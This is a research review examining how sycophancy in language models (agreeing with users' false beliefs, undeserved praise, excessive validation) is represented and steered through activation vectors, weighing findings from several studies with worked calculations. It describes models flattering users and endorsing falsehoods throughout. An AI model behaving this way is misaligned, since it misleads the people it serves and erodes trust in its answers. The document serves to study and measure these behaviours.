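*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Agreement is sycophantic when the model repeats a user's false belief, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine when it repeats a true one, such as 18 − 12 = 6. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right.

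A model that doesn't know the answer may agree with the user out of ignorance, so the researchers kept only questions that the model reliably got right when no one had stated an opinion. To make sure that the praise was undeserved, they introduced the user as a professor of mathematics. Their nine datasets cover arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in.

The vector for each behaviour was a difference of means, taken at the last token of the reply. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise vector's cosine with each agreement vector stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

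Next, they added each vector to three models. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. The coefficient α multiplies the raw difference of means.

| Model | Vector | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
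| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Praise separates well from agreement in the two Qwen models. In Llama, however, the praise vector's largest side effect on agreement was bigger than the sycophantic agreement vector's effect on sycophantic agreement. The praise scores also come from an artificial test, in which the model completed "you are" with an adjective and a classifier judged whether the adjective was flattering. A vector could change that adjective without making the model flatter anyone in an ordinary reply.

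Steering sycophantic agreement had little effect on genuine agreement, and vice versa, but this is limited evidence for separate directions because a single direction for agreement could produce both results. Before steering, the models agreed with all the correct claims and almost none of the incorrect ones. A vector that made a model agree with everything would raise sycophantic agreement from near zero but leave genuine agreement unchanged, because it couldn't go any higher. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered genuine agreement only downwards, and a vector that made the model disagree with everything would lower it while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero.

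On a harder test of 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B without steering agreed with the user's false claim in 49.8% of cases and with a true one in 6.2%, so both rates had room to rise. The sycophantic agreement vector raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 percentage points and with true claims by 0.1. The genuine agreement vector raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and with false claims by 0.9. This is better evidence that the two directions are separate, but the effects are small for a steering strength of 32, which by the paper's formula is 32 times the raw difference of means.

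### Agreement combined with falsehood

A model could show this pattern without any direction specific to sycophancy. Suppose that it has one direction for agreeing with the user and another, perpendicular to it, for stating something true. The four possible replies then have these activations:

| | Reply is true | Reply is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Disagrees | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

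Sycophantic agreement is (1, −1), and the other three replies average (−1/3, 1/3). The difference of means is (4/3, −4/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (4/3, 4/3), which is perpendicular to it. If the second number has size t instead of 1, the cosine between the two vectors is

(1 − t²) / (1 + t²)

This formula can reproduce the figures from Qwen. An early layer that has hardly begun to compute whether the reply is true might have t = 0.07, which gives a cosine of 0.99. A later layer with t = 0.93 gives a cosine of 0.07.

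Steering would also look selective. Adding (1, −1) pushes the model towards agreeing and towards saying something false. Both pushes increase sycophantic agreement, because agreeing with a user who is wrong means saying something false. They oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. An experimenter could build separate vectors for agreement and truth, subtract the truth vector from the agreement vector, and compare the result with the sycophantic agreement vector. If they match, sycophantic agreement can still be steered, but as a combination of two simpler directions.

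They also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations. Their vectors could then no longer detect that behaviour but could still detect the other two. The loss of detection was mathematically guaranteed, because the removed directions include the vector used to detect the behaviour, so it doesn't show that the model needs those directions in order to agree.

### Reducing agreement with true statements

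If a general direction for agreement exists, steering against sycophancy could make a model reject the truth. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B with 25 topics. For each topic, the user took one side in one conversation and the opposite side in another. The model usually agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. It agreed that the Earth is round but not that it is flat.

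At layer 8, Buchan added a vector pointing from agreeing answers towards disagreeing ones, scaled to twice the difference of means. On the topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89% from 93%. Agreement with correct statements of fact fell by 14% from 96%. The vector therefore wasn't specific to sycophancy, although it affected sycophantic answers much more than factual ones.

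The model represented the two kinds of agreement differently. Their main directions of variation had an overlap of 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 when the agreeing answers were split in half at random. But the steering vector was equally close to both kinds, so steering with it couldn't make use of the difference.

This is compatible with the results from Qwen. Buchan built the vector from all agreeing answers, not only sycophantic ones, and used an early layer, where Vennemeyer and colleagues also found sycophantic agreement hard to tell apart from other agreement. The more a model had agreed with both sides of a topic, the more steering changed its answers (a correlation of 0.88, and 0.84 on 12 new topics). Steering towards disagreement in general may work best where the model leans only weakly to either side, which could make it look like steering against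 sycophancy.

### Sharp definitions and messier conversations

The separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement is weaker in messier examples. SYCON-Bench tests models in conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief over several turns. Vennemeyer and colleagues built new vectors from labelled replies to this benchmark. The sycophantic agreement vector made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 per conversation.

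Whether the directions are separate also depends on the kinds of sycophancy compared and on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) built one vector for sycophancy about facts and another for opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other's questions as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion vector moved opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 points, but the factual vector moved it over only 19.

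Giving in to pushback may be harder to steer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) defines sycophancy as abandoning a correct answer after the user challenges it. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), probes in that study could read this behaviour from the residual stream, but steering worked only through a few attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. The second paper found no usable direction for capitulation in its own two models.

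Two vectors can also be nearly perpendicular and still change the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector built from sycophantic and honest answers with ready-made vectors for roles. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reviews work of this kind in which vectors for doubtful or scrutinising personas reduced sycophancy 68 to 98% as much as the purpose-built vector did, though they pointed in largely unrelated directions. Praise and agreement could likewise have perpendicular vectors and still affect some of the same behaviour.

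The clean separation in Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiment is probably due largely to its examples. A sum has one right answer, and undeserved praise is an extra sentence that the experimenter can add or leave out. Each behaviour can therefore be varied alone, which is an advantage over the EPITOME replies, but the examples exclude cases where the behaviours are hard to tell apart. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that emotional validation and accepting a user's framing, which they didn't test, may also be forms of sycophancy.

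### When comfort counts as sycophancy

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, or public self-image. This definition covers personal advice, where there may be no false claim for the model to agree with.

In *ELEPHANT* (2026), the later version of this work, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, versus 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, versus 60%. In a separate test, the models received the two sides of a moral conflict in different conversations. In 48% of cases, they told each side that it had done nothing wrong.

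The second finding is stronger evidence of sycophancy, because at least one of the two answers must be misplaced. Validation, however, may be appropriate. One reply that the 2025 version lists as sycophantic tells someone waiting for a text message that "it's completely understandable to feel anxious". The same sentence would count towards empathy on the EPITOME scale. A vector that added such sentences could raise a model's empathy and sycophancy scores together simply because both scales count the same words.

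*FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT's tests for sycophancy. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed those tests but mostly failed a separate test of whether they offered suitable validation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) finds that people responded well to the excitement in sycophancy but not to the obsequiousness.

The "steering" in *ELEPHANT* is further training, not a change to activations. The closest activation-level test is *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026). It trained linear probes to detect a model's assumptions about the user, such as that they are "seeking validation", and used the probes to steer social sycophancy. If a model comforts people because it assumes they want comfort, an experimenter could use this approach to correct the assumption only for users who want information.

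### What training for warmth shows

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote model replies from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. After this training, the models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often on average.

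When the user added a false belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. They already made 6.8 points more errors on the same questions without the false belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra sycophancy. A user's sadness widened the gap about as much, to 11.9 points, even when the user stated no belief.

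Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training in general did not cause the warm models' extra errors. Asking for warmth in the instructions produced a similar trade-off, but smaller and less consistent.

This is good evidence that making a model warmer can make it less reliable. It doesn't show that warmth and agreement share a direction, because training changes many weights at once and may have produced the two behaviors separately. One could test this by running the original and warm models on the same conversations and averaging the differences between their activations. If removing this shift's component along a sycophantic agreement vector stopped the extra agreement but kept the warmth, warmth and agreement would be at least partly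 separable.

### Does steering warmth increase false agreement?

Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude linked vectors for happy and loving emotions to sycophancy. A 2026 experiment, published as a forum post, tested the link in two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. The experimenters generated 600 short stories for each of 12 core emotions and 9 states related to compliance or avoiding conflict, then built a vector for each emotion and state. Steering with the average of the happy, loving and proud vectors made both models' replies to false claims, bad business ideas and similar prompts warmer and more sycophantic.

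The average of the approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing vectors also increased sycophancy, from about 20% to 80% in Qwen. But this compliance vector was similar to the positive-emotion vector, with a cosine of 0.74 in Qwen. It no longer increased sycophancy after the experimenters subtracted its positive part, whereas the positive vector still did after they subtracted its compliance part. They concluded that approval-seeking doesn't drive sycophancy.

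The subtraction can't establish this. If effects add up, the remainder's effect is proportional to the compliance vector's effect minus 0.74 times the positive vector's. Suppose the compliance vector adds 6 points of sycophancy and the positive vector adds 10. The remainder then comes out at 6 − 7.4 = −1.4, even though seeking approval made the model more sycophantic in this example. The reported reduction in Qwen's sycophancy is also tiny, from about 20% to 18% on 100 prompts. The post does support the claim that positive emotion vectors can raise warmth and sycophancy together.

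Happy and proud texts are livelier as well as more pleasant than neutral ones, and it may be the liveliness, or arousal, that makes a model agree more with users. Raising arousal made Llama agree more often with users' political opinions and had a similar effect on Sun and colleagues' two other sets of opinion questions, while the effect of valence (pleasantness) was less consistent.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* steered warmth and sycophancy directly, and reports these scores:

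| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophantic | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmer | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after orthogonalising | 51.5 | 42.0 |

Reducing sycophancy more than halved the warmth score. Adding warmth on its own left sycophancy unchanged, but sycophancy was already near its ceiling, according to the paper, and the vector added only 4.5 points of warmth. When sycophancy had first been reduced, leaving more room for a rise, plain addition of the warmth vector raised it from 46.0 to 51.5. The scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test questions. The rise would then be 11 questions, which could be chance.

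Orthogonalising preserved more warmth, probably because of how far it moves the activation along each steering vector rather than because it finds purer directions. By the paper's formulas, the method rewrites each activation in coordinates that correspond to the two vectors, changes one coordinate and converts back, which is the same as adding a multiple of that coordinate's vector. For example, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 4) has coordinates −1 and 5. Raising the first coordinate by 1 and converting back gives (3, 4), the same result as adding (1, 0).

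None of these experiments adds an EPITOME vector and then measures how often the model agrees with a user's false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues' questions would suit such a test because each has a version in which the user states a false belief and a version without one. If adding an Emotional Reactions vector increased errors equally in both versions, it would have made the model less accurate in general. If it increased errors mainly in the version with the false belief, it would have made the model more sycophantic.
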